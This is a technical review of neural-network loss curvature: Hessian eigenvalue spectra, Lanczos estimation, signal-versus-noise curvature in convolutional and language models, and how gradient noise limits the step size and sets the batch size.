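Depth can also separate outliers from the bulk. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) derives this for linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Suppose a network has L layers and already passes signals equally well from r input directions to r output directions. If an input direction and an output direction are both in use, all L layers can adjust the connection between them, and their contributions to the curvature add up. If only one of the two is in use, only one layer, the first or the last, can adjust the connection. Curvature is therefore L times as large when both directions are in use as when only one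 is. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs, ten layers and r = 10, there are 100 eigenvalues ten times as large as another 1,800, and the rest are zero. This happens without any class structure in the data, so depth is a possible cause of outliers in real networks alongside clustered gradients, and counting outliers may not be enough to distinguish the two causes.

Some methods simplify the Hessian by ignoring the entries that link different layers. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, tested this simplification on a Qwen language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, repeated the calculation with only one layer's part of the vector, and compared the two results within that layer. Leaving out the other layers caused an average error of 94% of the full result. If that error is accurate, nearly nine tenths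 of the Hessian's squared size lies in the links between layers. On a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, the error was 121% and the two results pointed in unrelated directions. Strong links between layers could cause this, but so could numerical error in both calculations.

Even a simple change of architecture can have an unclear effect on curvature. ResNets contain residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. Ghorbani and colleagues found that all the eigenvalues of ResNet-32 were much closer to zero in a version without these connections. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) found instead that removing them generally made the largest eigenvalue and the sum of all eigenvalues slightly larger, in networks of 20 to 56 layers. Both studies used the CIFAR-10 image collection.

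### Rare tokens

In Kunstner and Bach's linear language model, the eigenvalues were the frequencies of the preceding tokens. Unequal frequencies among the tokens to be predicted cause a similar problem. In a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss and a separate row of weights for each token it can predict, the curvature for token k's row is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, with each example weighted by pₖ(1 − pₖ), where pₖ is the predicted probability of token k. If all tokens start with the same probability, all rows start with the same curvature. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the weight is about 0.09 for a token that makes up 10% of the text and about 0.00001 for one that appears once in 100,000 tokens, so the common token's row has about 9,000 times the curvature of the rare token's row.

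*On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (2025) points out that gradients are small for rare classes too, so common and rare classes need different step sizes. This matters for text data because rare tokens together make up a large fraction of it.

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) provides evidence that class imbalance itself slows SGD. The slowdown also appeared in linear models and in an image classifier trained with similarly unbalanced labels, so it does not require text or a transformer. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD's performance.

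### Measuring a spectrum without the matrix

The Hessian H of a large network does not fit in memory, but a computer can still multiply it by any vector v. The dot product of the gradient g with v is a single number, and the gradient of that number with respect to the parameters is Hv. Yao and colleagues note that this takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature uses Hessian-vector products to estimate the Hessian's whole spectrum. It starts with a random vector of length 1 and multiplies it by the Hessian H. It then subtracts the part of the result along the starting vector and rescales the remainder to length 1 to get a second vector. It repeats this for m steps, keeping each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. In terms of these m vectors, the Hessian becomes a small matrix T, with nonzero entries only on the diagonal and immediately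 beside it. Each eigenvalue of T stands for a group of Hessian eigenvalues, and the squared first entry of the corresponding eigenvector estimates the fraction of all Hessian eigenvalues in that group.

For the bowl with curvatures 100 and 1, multiplying a unit starting vector along the diagonal by H gives a component of 50.5 along the diagonal and one of 49.5 perpendicular to it. After the second step, T has rows (50.5, 49.5) and (49.5, 50.5). Its eigenvalues are 100 and 1, with a weight of one half each, which is exactly the bowl's spectrum. In a real network, m is tiny compared with the number of parameters, so the result is an approximation that is most accurate for the largest eigenvalues.

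Ghorbani and colleagues checked the method on a network with 15,910 parameters, small enough for them to compute every eigenvalue. Eighty steps reproduced a slightly smoothed version of the exact spectrum to about 14 decimal places. But on large models, rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, and false copies of eigenvalues appear. *HessFormer* (2025) could not go beyond about ten steps for this reason when estimating the spectrum of a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters. Meterez and colleagues avoided the problem by storing all 1,200 vectors and repeatedly making them perpendicular again, which took about 750 gigabytes of memory spread over 16 processors.

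Their rule of thumb is that m steps can resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. By that rule, the main measurements differ greatly in how far they reach:

| Network | Lanczos steps | Smallest resolvable eigenvalue, relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2019 | 90 | 1/8,100 |
| DeepSeek, 70 billion parameters, 2025 | 10 | 1/100 |
| OpenAI open-weight model, 120 billion parameters, 2026 | 10 | 1/100 |
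| Language model, 150 million parameters, 2026 | 1,200 | 1/1,440,000 |

The measurements of the largest models therefore say almost nothing about their flat directions.

The amount of text seems to matter less. Meterez and colleagues found no significant difference between spectra computed on 10 million and 100 million tokens. Granziol and Juarev also saw little change in a 160-million-parameter model when they used 30 times as much data.

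For very large models, which must be split across many processors, Granziol and Juarev approximated Hv with a finite difference. They subtracted the gradient at w − εv from the gradient at w + εv and divided by 2ε. LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter had warned in 1992, about a similar estimate, that a smaller perturbation is more accurate in principle but more prone to numerical error. In Granziol and Juarev's tests on the 160-million-parameter model, clear outliers appeared for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01 the outliers disappeared, and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

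### Spectra of image classifiers

Ghorbani and colleagues followed the spectrum throughout training. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start but disappeared within the first 1% of steps. For the rest of training, over 99.99% of the eigenvalues lay near zero. In ResNet-32, which has about 460,000 parameters, that leaves fewer than 50 eigenvalues farther from zero.

Although these eigenvalues are small, they made up almost half of the total absolute mass in the version without batch normalization. That version's outliers were also much larger relative to the bulk, so the rule of about one outlier per class does not hold for every architecture.

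The relative size of the negative eigenvalues after training depended on the dataset. Sagun and colleagues found them orders of magnitude smaller than the positive ones, and Ghorbani and colleagues saw the same on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the absolute values of a trained ResNet-18's negative eigenvalues summed to 0.434, against 0.449 for the positive ones. The sums of squares, which give more weight to large eigenvalues, differed proportionally more, at 0.025 for the negative eigenvalues and 0.036 for the positive ones.

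The decomposition of the Hessian suggests why. A network can fit CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, which leaves few of the errors that the residual part depends on, but substantial errors remained on ImageNet. For much the same reason, Ghorbani and colleagues suspected that the earlier finding was an artifact of small datasets.

### Spectra of language models

Language models do not fit their training text perfectly either, and they too have negative curvature. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) shifted the whole spectrum upward in its calculations to allow for negative eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model, which they took as a sign that it had not memorized the test text. They call this result only indicative because they did not know what data the model was trained on.

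Meterez and colleagues provide the most detailed spectrum so far. Their 150-million-parameter transformer had a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. In the runs with 1 and 64 sequences per batch, the spectrum split at about rank 8,192 into a group of large eigenvalues and a long tail. The eigenvectors of the large group lay mostly in the last layer (the unembedding), which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. This group resembles the outliers of image classifiers, with thousands of tokens in place of ten classes. The split disappeared at 1,024 sequences per batch, which they attribute to their optimizer, Adam, rescaling the curvature.

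The tail of the eigenvalue spectrum follows a power law. The i-th largest eigenvalue was roughly proportional to i^(−0.96) for the Gauss–Newton matrix and to i^(−0.65) for the full Hessian. These exponents were the same for all batch sizes, with or without Adam's rescaling. The tail's eigenvectors, which are the flat directions, were spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to their numbers of parameters.

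The spectrum hardly changed between the middle and the end of training, but it can change quickly earlier on. In language models with 93 million and 170 million parameters, Zhou and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue was very low at initialization, jumped after the first update and then fell sharply.

Meterez and colleagues also estimated the loss remaining in each direction as the squared slope along it divided by twice the eigenvalue. The derivation of power-law loss curves assumed that the i-th direction's share of the loss was proportional to i^(−b), with b above 1. They measured b at the end of training, with Adam's rescaling applied, in the part of the tail they could resolve. It was between 0.1 and 0.2 with the Gauss–Newton matrix and between 0.3 and 0.6 with the full Hessian. With b that low, most of the remaining loss in this part of the spectrum is in its flatter directions.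 This may not have been true at the start of training, because the optimizer had removed much of the loss in the steep directions by the end.

### Random probes are not spectra

A cheaper kind of measurement moves the parameters a small distance both ways along a random direction z and computes

c = (L(w + εz) − 2L(w) + L(w − εz))/ε²

On a quadratic, c equals z·Hz, which combines all the eigenvalues. If the entries of z are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of c over many probes is the sum of the eigenvalues. In the bowl with curvatures 100 and 1, every probe gives exactly 101. A round bowl with both curvatures equal to 50.5 also gives 101, so we can't use the probe to distinguish a condition number of 100 from one of 1.

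In *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) applied 8,000 of these probes to Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on a film-review classification task. They report values of both signs, spread over eight orders of magnitude, and conclude that the loss is very ill-conditioned. It may well be, but the probes do not measure conditioning. A vector of 8 billion entries of ±1 has a squared length of 8 billion, so a probe value of 100 million, the largest given in one part of the paper, means a curvature of only about 0.0125 per unit of distance.

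The probes also move the parameters further than ε = 0.0001 suggests. Each parameter moves by only that much, but the whole vector moves by about 9, and the curvature may change over that distance. Dividing by ε² also multiplies any rounding error in the loss by 100 million. Elsewhere the paper gives the curvature range as −40⁸ to 30⁸. The lower figure is probably a misprint. Because the loss cannot be negative, that figure would require a loss of more than 30,000 before the parameters moved at all. The values are still useful for the paper's purpose of shortening steps along random directions where the loss bends sharply.

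## Curvature from signal and curvature from noise in the data

We cannot tell from a measured spectrum which curvature comes from useful features and which comes from noise, but we can calculate both in a simple enough model. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built such a model in 2020 to explain why convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, learn some patterns much more slowly than others. Their model deals with noise in the inputs, while a later model of language deals with labels that are hard to predict, which affect curvature differently.

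### A trainable filter behind a fixed one

Each input in the 2020 model is a list of D numbers:

x = εy e_ℓ + w

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The vector e_ℓ has a 1 in position ℓ and zeros elsewhere, so the label affects only coordinate ℓ, with strength ε. The remaining term, w, is data noise whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σ².

The coordinates stand for spatial frequencies, from broad shading to fine stripes. This makes convolution easy to describe, because it multiplies each frequency by its own factor. Many image networks also have pooling layers, which shrink an image by merging neighbouring pixels, for example by averaging them. Averaging blurs the image, which keeps broad patterns but weakens fine ones.

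The network is linear in its input:

f(x) = θᵀA(m ⊙ φ ⊙ x)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The trainable filter φ represents a stack of convolutional layers, and the fixed filter m represents the blurring from pooling. Pooling then keeps only one value in every S, which adds frequencies together in groups of S. The matrix A performs this addition and divides by √S. The trainable output weights are θ. The prediction is the sum over all frequencies of aᵢmᵢφᵢxᵢ, where aᵢ is the output weight for frequency i's group, divided by √S.

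As long as m_ℓ is not zero, this network can solve the task equally well wherever the signal is. It can make φ_ℓ large enough to compensate for a small m_ℓ and set the other entries of φ to zero. So if some positions take longer to learn, the cause is the loss surface, not a lack of information.

### How the Hessian splits in two

The loss is the squared error, (y − f)². Consider only the filter φ for now. The prediction is linear in φ, so the residual part of the Hessian vanishes and the Gauss–Newton part remains. The sensitivity of the output to φᵢ is aᵢmᵢxᵢ, so the entry in row i and column j is

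2aᵢaⱼmᵢmⱼ · (average of xᵢxⱼ)

For two different coordinates, the average of xᵢxⱼ is zero, because the noise is independent and the signal occupies only one coordinate. When i = j, the average is σ², or ε² + σ² if i is the signal coordinate ℓ. The Hessian is therefore diagonal, with curvature 2aᵢ²mᵢ²σ² along a noise coordinate and 2a_ℓ²m_ℓ²(ε² + σ²) along the signal coordinate.

The last step is to average over the random initial output weights, which have variance σ_θ². This gives Lemma 1 of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues:

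average Hessian = 2σ_θ²ε²m_ℓ² (in position ℓ only) + 2σ_θ²σ² · diag(m²)

The first term comes from the signal and the second from the noise. The lemma omits a factor of 1/S that multiplies both terms. The signal adds curvature along only one frequency, while noise adds it along every frequency the fixed filter lets through.

A single network can differ a lot from the average over initializations. The square of a Gaussian weight is less than 2% of its mean about one time in ten, and more than 2.7 times its mean just as often. A frequency that passes easily through m can therefore still have low curvature in a given network if its output weight started near zero.

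The proof, which covers φ and θ together, also contains a minor error that does not affect the lemma. The error is the inference that the Hessian entries linking φ and θ average to zero because the labels do. These entries contain the product of the label and the input, which averages ε in the signal coordinate, so one of the entries is −2εm_ℓ/√S. When both layers train from small initial weights, this entry produces negative curvature, as at the saddle point of the network with two weights.

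### The signal-to-noise curvature ratio

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues summarize the lemma in one number, the curvature due to the signal divided by the largest curvature due to noise:

ζ(ℓ) = ε²m_ℓ² / (σ² max m²)

They argue that training is fast when ζ is far above 1 and much slower when it is around 1 or below.

One example has three frequencies with m² = (1, 0.25, 0.04), signal strength ε = 1 and noise level σ = 0.5. It uses half the squared error and sets every aᵢ to 1, so that the common factors disappear. The noise curvatures are then 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.01. The signal adds 1, 0.25 or 0.04, depending on its position, so ζ is 4, 1 or 0.16.

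With the output weights fixed, the loss is exactly quadratic in φ, so each step multiplies the error along a direction of curvature λ by the usual factor of 1 − ηλ. The table gives the number of steps needed to reduce the error in the signal weight at least a hundredfold, with η = 1/λ_max. It includes a second version of the data, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used in their experiments. In that version the noise is orthogonal to the signal, so the signal coordinate has no noise.

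| Signal coordinate | ζ | Steps with orthogonal noise | Steps with noise in every coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0.16 | 27 | 21 |

When the signal is in the third coordinate, the steepest direction comes from the noise in the first coordinate and has curvature 0.25, so η is 4. If the noise is orthogonal to the signal, the signal direction has curvature 0.04 and each step multiplies the signal error by 0.84. Noise in every coordinate raises that curvature to 0.05, which lowers the factor to 0.8.

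This example has no slowdown at ζ = 1, because the signal direction is at least as steep as any other. The slowdown appears gradually as ζ falls below 1.

These counts leave out the noise weights, which start at random values and must shrink to zero. With orthogonal noise and the signal in the first coordinate, the noise weight in the third coordinate takes 459 steps to shrink a hundredfold. This slow decay adds little to the loss, because an error in that weight raises the loss only a hundredth as much as an equal error in the signal weight.

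### When a small ratio does not mean slow training

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite Ghorbani and colleagues for the link between ζ and speed. Ghorbani and colleagues' argument concerns a slightly different ratio, that of a direction's total curvature to the largest curvature in any direction, regardless of the sources of either.

With orthogonal noise and ζ below 1, the two ratios are equal, provided that the frequency with the largest m² is not the signal's own. (It cannot be if ε is at least as large as σ.) If there is noise in every coordinate, it also steepens the signal direction. When a noise direction is the steepest, the signal direction's relative curvature is then

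ζ(1 + σ²/ε²)

In the example above, this raises 0.16 to 0.2. Stronger noise makes a much larger difference. Suppose the fixed filter passes all frequencies equally, with m² = 1, and that ε = 1 and σ = 3. The ratio ζ is 1/9 wherever the signal is. With orthogonal noise, the curvature is 1 along the signal and 9 in every other direction, so reducing the signal error a hundredfold takes 40 steps. With noise in every coordinate, the signal direction is the steepest, with curvature 10, so the same reduction takes only one step.

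A small ζ therefore does not necessarily make full-batch descent slow. This conclusion and the step counts are calculated from the lemma, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues do not report them.

Descent reaches its minimum sooner here, but the predictions at that minimum are worse. Noise in the signal coordinate makes it impossible to recover the label exactly, and the best linear prediction has a mean squared error of σ²/(ε² + σ²), or 0.9 when σ = 3.

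The ratio also describes only the start of training, because the curvature along φ changes as the output weights learn. In the three-frequency example with orthogonal noise and the signal in the third coordinate, m₃ = 0.2, so the product a₃φ₃ must reach 5 for the network to predict the label exactly. If the two weights grow to the same size, a₃² is also 5, and the curvature along φ₃ rises from 0.04 to 0.2 as the network learns the signal.

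Ghorbani and colleagues use ζ for a different ratio, the largest Hessian eigenvalue divided by the K-th largest, where K is the number of classes. They take a high value as a sign of outliers that slow training, whereas a high value of the 2020 ratio is supposed to mean fast training. In the three-frequency example with orthogonal noise and two classes, their ratio is 16 when the signal is in the first coordinate and 4 when it is in the third. The 2020 ratio is 4 in the first case and 0.16 in the second.

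### What oscillation can and cannot explain

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the slowdown at low ζ to large oscillations along the steep noise directions. In full-batch descent with fixed output weights, these oscillations cannot slow the learning of the signal, because the Hessian is diagonal and each entry of φ moves independently.

With orthogonal noise and the signal in the third coordinate, raising the step size η from 4 to 7 makes the noise weight in the first coordinate overshoot at every step, with a factor of −0.75. The signal error still shrinks faster, by a factor of 0.72 per step, and falls a hundredfold in 15 steps instead of 27. The steep noise direction slows learning because it keeps η below 8.

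Oscillations last at a stable step size only if the gradient is noisy. In any minibatch, the label correlates by chance with some of the noise coordinates, which pushes their weights away from zero again. With orthogonal noise, these pushes fade as the predictions become exact, but with noise in every coordinate they never stop. The lemma does not involve minibatches, so it supports the part of the claim about limited step size but not the part about persistent oscillation.

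### Convergence times in image networks

To test whether real networks have similar biases, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues made many artificial datasets, each with 10,000 grayscale training images of 32 by 32 pixels. The two classes in each dataset differed only in the sign of a single wave pattern, with its own frequency and orientation. The signal strength was 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 in every orthogonal direction. The researchers trained several common convolutional networks on these datasets with SGD and counted the iterations needed to reach a small training loss.

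The networks took much longer to converge for some wave patterns than for others, and which patterns were slow depended on the architecture. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the data as having little noise. The noise is small in any single direction, but the 1,023 noise directions together contain about 256 times as much energy (squared signal strength) as the wave pattern.

According to the paper's *Supplementary material* (2020), every run lasted 20 epochs with a batch size of 128 and a step size that started at 0.5 and decreased linearly. The runs were not extensively tuned and are meant to show only relative differences between datasets.

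Using the same schedule for every dataset makes the cause of the differences harder to identify. A signal that passes weakly through the network has low curvature and is slow to learn at a fixed step size, even without noise. In the three-frequency example with no noise and η = 0.5, the hundredfold reduction takes 7 steps for a signal in the first coordinate and 228 for one in the third. The experiments show that the direction of the signal affects speed, but not that noise curvature is the reason. A more direct test would vary the noise level for a single pattern and retune the step size each time.

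A conference reviewer of the paper by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also found it unclear how convergence speed could identify a network's preferred directions, but later wrote that the response had settled most of the concerns.

A simulation of the linear model with 128 frequencies and pooling by a factor of four comes closer to testing the lemma. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite its loss curves as evidence that convergence is much slower at low ζ. The table gives our estimates of the size of the effect for a filter that averages four neighbouring values, assuming the same signal and noise levels as before, orthogonal noise, fixed output weights of equal size and η = 1/λ_max.

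| Values per cycle of the wave | m² | ζ | Steps for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very many | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 5.3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 9 |
| 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.09 | 49 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Never |

In the last row, every average covers exactly one cycle and is therefore zero. The filter has erased the signal, so no step size can recover it. When each average covers slightly less than one cycle, the signal is still fully recoverable but slow to learn.

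A real convolutional network has no single filter m. The nearest equivalent is its neural anisotropy directions, which are the input directions ranked by how easily the architecture separates data along them. In the linear pooling model, these are the frequencies in order of m². For other architectures, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimate them from the gradient of the output with respect to the input in many randomly initialized networks.

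*Supplementary material* shows that neither logistic regression nor a fully connected network with one hidden layer and no bias terms has such preferences. For logistic regression, which has no fixed filter, the ratio would be ε²/σ² for every signal direction.

*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) reports that directions predicted from a linear approximation of a network also rank how well convolutional networks do on such datasets, though the paper notes that the approximation is not guaranteed to hold for deep networks. This evidence concerns performance, and curvature's effect on what a network learns is a separate question from its effect on how fast the network learns.

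### From squared error to cross-entropy

The lemma assumes squared error, but the image networks were trained with cross-entropy. For two classes, cross-entropy weights each example's curvature by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. If every prediction starts near 0.5, this factor is about 0.25 for all examples, so it scales the signal and noise curvatures equally and leaves ζ unchanged.

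Later the factor shrinks, faster for some examples than for others. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked the largest Gauss–Newton eigenvalue in a small fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10. It rose and then fell with cross-entropy, but rose and stayed high with squared error.

Unlike squared error, cross-entropy also has no minimum at finite weights when the noise is orthogonal. A network can then separate the classes perfectly, after which the loss keeps falling as the weights grow without limit. The step counts calculated for squared error therefore have no exact counterpart in the experiments.

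Low curvature late in training does not make huge steps safe either. According to *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026), step-size limits derived from the Hessian can be wrong by orders of magnitude for cross-entropy. As the logit margin (how far the correct answer's score leads) increases, curvature falls exponentially, while the distance over which the loss's Taylor series converges grows only linearly. For the two-class loss at p = 0.99, the margin is 4.6 and the curvature with respect to the margin is 0.0099. The step-size rule for a quadratic bowl would allow a step size of 202, but the series converges only for margin changes up to about 5.6.

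### Unpredictable and near-certain tokens

Unpredictable labels don't change a linear model's curvature with squared error, but they do with cross-entropy, where the curvature depends on p(1 − p) and p is the predicted probability. The best prediction for an unpredictable label spreads probability over several answers, which keeps p(1 − p) larger than it would be for a near-certain label.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect to explain why language models have both steep and flat directions. Its bigram model uses an artificial language in which the first token is a city and the second is the name of one of its residents. All cities are equally common, but in some nearly everyone has the same name, while in others names vary widely. The model is a table of logits with a row for each city and a column for each name.

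With only two possible names, the prediction for a city depends on a single number z, the difference between its two logits. If a share p of residents has the first name, the curvature along z at the minimum is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a city split evenly and 0.0099 for one where 99% have the first name. Raising z by 1 moves the first city's prediction from 50% to 73%, but the second's only from 99% to 99.6%.

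For gradient descent on the two values of z, a step size of 4 is ideal for the even city. Near the minimum, this step size removes about 4% of the near-certain city's error per step, so reducing that error a hundredfold takes 114 steps. Before training, when the model predicts 50% for both cities, both have curvature 0.25, and the near-certain city's direction becomes flat only as the model learns that city's probability.

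With more than two names, each city has several curvatures. For a city with name probabilities q₁, q₂, …, the Hessian block has qⱼ(1 − qⱼ) on its diagonal. Wen and colleagues prove that at the minimum the sum of its eigenvalues is

1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …)

which is the probability that two randomly chosen residents have different names. By this measure, more uncertainty always means more curvature. But the sum does not determine the step size, which depends on the largest eigenvalue. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) gives an upper limit of 1/2 for that eigenvalue, reached when two answers are equally likely. If k names are equally likely, the block has k − 1 eigenvalues equal to 1/k, and the rest are zero.

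| Next token | Sum of eigenvalues | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| One at 99%, another at 1% | 0.0198 | 0.0198 |
| Two equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten equally likely | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 100 equally likely | 0.99 | 0.01 |

(For two names, the largest eigenvalue is twice p(1 − p), because it measures movement in the two logits instead of in their difference.)

A city with 100 equally likely names has the highest total curvature in the table, but each of its directions is less sharply curved than the sharpest direction of the 99% city. Cities with two equally likely names have the most sharply curved directions. Less predictable names therefore produce more total curvature, but not always more curvature in individual directions.

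Wen and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof that steep and flat directions separate. They assume that, for some small γ, every name in an unpredictable city has probability above 8γ, and one name in each near-certain city has probability above 1 − γ. The nonzero curvatures of the unpredictable cities are then all above 8γ, and the curvatures of the near-certain cities are below 2γ.

This assumption is very strict for large vocabularies. With ten names, γ must be below 1/80, so "near-certain" means a probability above 98.75%. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would mean above 99.99975%. The theorem shows that uncertainty can produce a clean split between steep and flat directions, but not that it does so in ordinary text. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) nevertheless cites the bigram model as theoretical support for a river-valley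 landscape in language modelling.

Tokens in real text also appear with unequal frequencies, and Kunstner and Bach showed that this alone can make curvature unequal. If some cities appear more often than others, each city's curvature is multiplied by its frequency. A city where 99% share one of two names has about four times the curvature of an evenly split city if it appears 100 times as often. Common, near-certain tokens can therefore have higher curvature than rare, unpredictable ones.

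Nor does a flat direction necessarily hold much of the remaining loss. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, study contexts in which k out of d possible next tokens are equally likely. They follow the excess loss under gradient flow, the limit of very small steps. With t as training time, it is approximately

log(d/k) − t/k early in training, and k(d − k)/(td) late in training

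With a large vocabulary, the loss on a context with ten possible continuations initially falls a tenth as fast as the loss on a context with only one. Late in training, its excess loss is still about ten times as large. The fully predictable context is in the flatter region by then because training has already removed most of its loss.

Wen and colleagues tested their account on GPT-2, a small language model. They fine-tuned it on sentences about the residents of invented cities, once with a constant step size and once with a decreasing one. The decreasing step size improved predictions more for cities with less predictable names, with a rank correlation of 0.388. For cities with nearly certain names, it gave a slightly higher average loss than the constant step size.

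This is expected if unpredictable names create steep directions, along which large steps keep the parameters oscillating. But the experiment did not measure curvature, and gradient noise could produce the same pattern. Zucchet and colleagues calculate that sampling a single next token at each step adds noise only when several tokens are possible. A smaller step size reduces the effect of that noise, so it would help the unpredictable cities most even if all the curvatures were equal.

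## How gradient noise limits the step size

Most of the step counts so far assume an exact gradient. With minibatches, each batch pushes the parameters in a slightly different direction, so even with a stable step size they end up fluctuating around the minimum. A smaller step size reduces the fluctuations but further slows progress along the flat directions. Noise can therefore require a step size far below the limit set by curvature.

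### The loss that noise leaves behind

Along one Hessian eigenvector with curvature λ, suppose that the minibatch gradient equals the true slope λe plus a random error ξ with mean zero and variance c. A step then gives

new e = (1 − ηλ)e − ηξ

The new random error is independent of e, so the variance v of e changes as follows:

new v = (1 − ηλ)²v + η²c

The first term shrinks the old fluctuations and the second adds fresh ones. The two balance at

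v = ηc/(λ(2 − ηλ))

and since the loss along this direction is half of λ times the squared error, the fluctuations leave an average loss of

ηc/(2(2 − ηλ))

This loss grows without limit as ηλ approaches 2. When ηλ is small, the loss is close to ηc/4, so halving the step size halves it. Doubling the batch size also halves it, because c is proportional to 1/B.

For the bowl with curvatures 100 and 1 and a step size of 0.01, the formula gives:

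| Noise variance, steep and flat | Loss left in the steep direction | Loss left in the flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 100 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |

When the gradient noise is equal in both directions, it moves the parameters about seven times as far along the flat direction as along the steep one, but the same displacement raises the loss much less in the flat direction. When the noise is proportional to curvature, as it was in the linear model with random label errors, the steep direction accounts for over 99% of the remaining loss.

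*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) tests a prediction of this kind on a small fully connected network and a small language model. It calculates the predicted variances from separate measurements of the noise and the Hessian eigenvalues, without fitting to the observed fluctuations. The predicted pattern of variances across eigenvectors agreed well with the measured one.

The formula assumes that the noise stays equally strong near the minimum, but in a network that can fit every training example, the noise shrinks as the errors shrink. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, trained a small and a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at many fixed step sizes, for 1.6 million steps each. The small network could not fit all the data, and its loss levelled off at a higher value when the step size was larger. The large network behaved the same way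 at moderate step sizes, but at small ones its loss kept falling towards zero.

Linear regression on one Gaussian input, with no label errors, has a similar threshold. The gradient noise there has variance 2λ²e²/B, so each step multiplies the mean squared error by (1 − ηλ)² + 2η²λ²/B. This factor is below 1 only if

η < 2/(λ(1 + 2/B))

With one example per batch, the step size limit is a third of the full-batch limit. Below this smaller limit, the gradient noise disappears as the error does. Above it, the fluctuations grow because the noise increases the error, which in turn increases the noise.

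### The best single step

Now let c stay constant and let the step size change at every step. From a current error e, the expected loss after one step is

½λ((1 − ηλ)²e² + η²c)

Setting its derivative with respect to η to zero gives the best step size,

η = (1/λ) · g²/(g² + c)

where g = λe is the mean gradient. This rule comes from *No More Pesky Learning Rates* (Schaul, Zhang and LeCun, 2012). The factor 1/λ is the step that would reach the minimum at once without noise, and the second factor is the share of the mean squared gradient that comes from signal. With λ = 1 and c = 1, the best step size is 0.99 at a distance of 10 from the minimum, 0.5 at a distance of 1 and 0.0099 at a distance of 0.1. A step twice as long as the best one leaves the expected loss unchanged, and a longer one raises it.

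Under this rule, the reciprocal of the mean squared error grows by λ²/c at every step. The error therefore eventually falls as 1/t, and the step size approaches 1/(λt).

That schedule depends on the curvature, so one schedule can't match directions with different curvatures. If the step size is 1/(λt), where λ is the curvature in one direction, the error in a direction five times flatter shrinks only as t^(−1/5), and reducing it tenfold means multiplying the number of steps by 100,000. Schaul and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in a simulation with curvature 1. The schedule 1/t beat every alternative they tried, including their own automatic method, while 0.2/t did very badly.

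The rule also assumes the curvature is fixed. *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt, 2025) applies a step-size bound of this type to networks that learn a long series of changing tasks with the Adam optimizer. The bound alone did not keep the networks trainable, because the measured sharpness fluctuated too much from step to step. Lowering the bound further when sharpness became erratic worked better.

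### The gradient noise scale

An optimizer with one step size for all directions has to weigh their signals and noises together. Write G for the true gradient, H for the Hessian and Σ for the covariance of single-example gradients. A step on a batch of B examples changes the expected loss from L to

L − η|G|² + ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

Here |G|² is the sum of the squared slopes, GᵀHG is the same sum with each term weighted by its curvature, and tr(HΣ) is the sum of the noise variances, also weighted by curvature. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, minimize this expression and obtain

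η = η_max/(1 + B_noise/B)

with η_max = |G|²/(GᵀHG) and B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

B_noise is the gradient noise scale. For B = 1, the formula matches the shared step size that Schaul and colleagues had derived for separate directions. When the batch size is well below the noise scale, doubling the batch nearly doubles the best step size and the progress per step. Well above it, the gradient estimate is already accurate, so a larger batch hardly helps.

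If the noise scale stays constant during a run, the formula also fixes the trade-off between steps and examples:

| Batch size | Steps, relative to the fewest possible | Examples, relative to the fewest possible |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the noise scale | 11 | 1.1 |
| Equal to the noise scale | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times the noise scale | 1.1 | 11 |

Larger batches reduce the number of training steps a run needs but increase the number of examples it must process. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as the one at which a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

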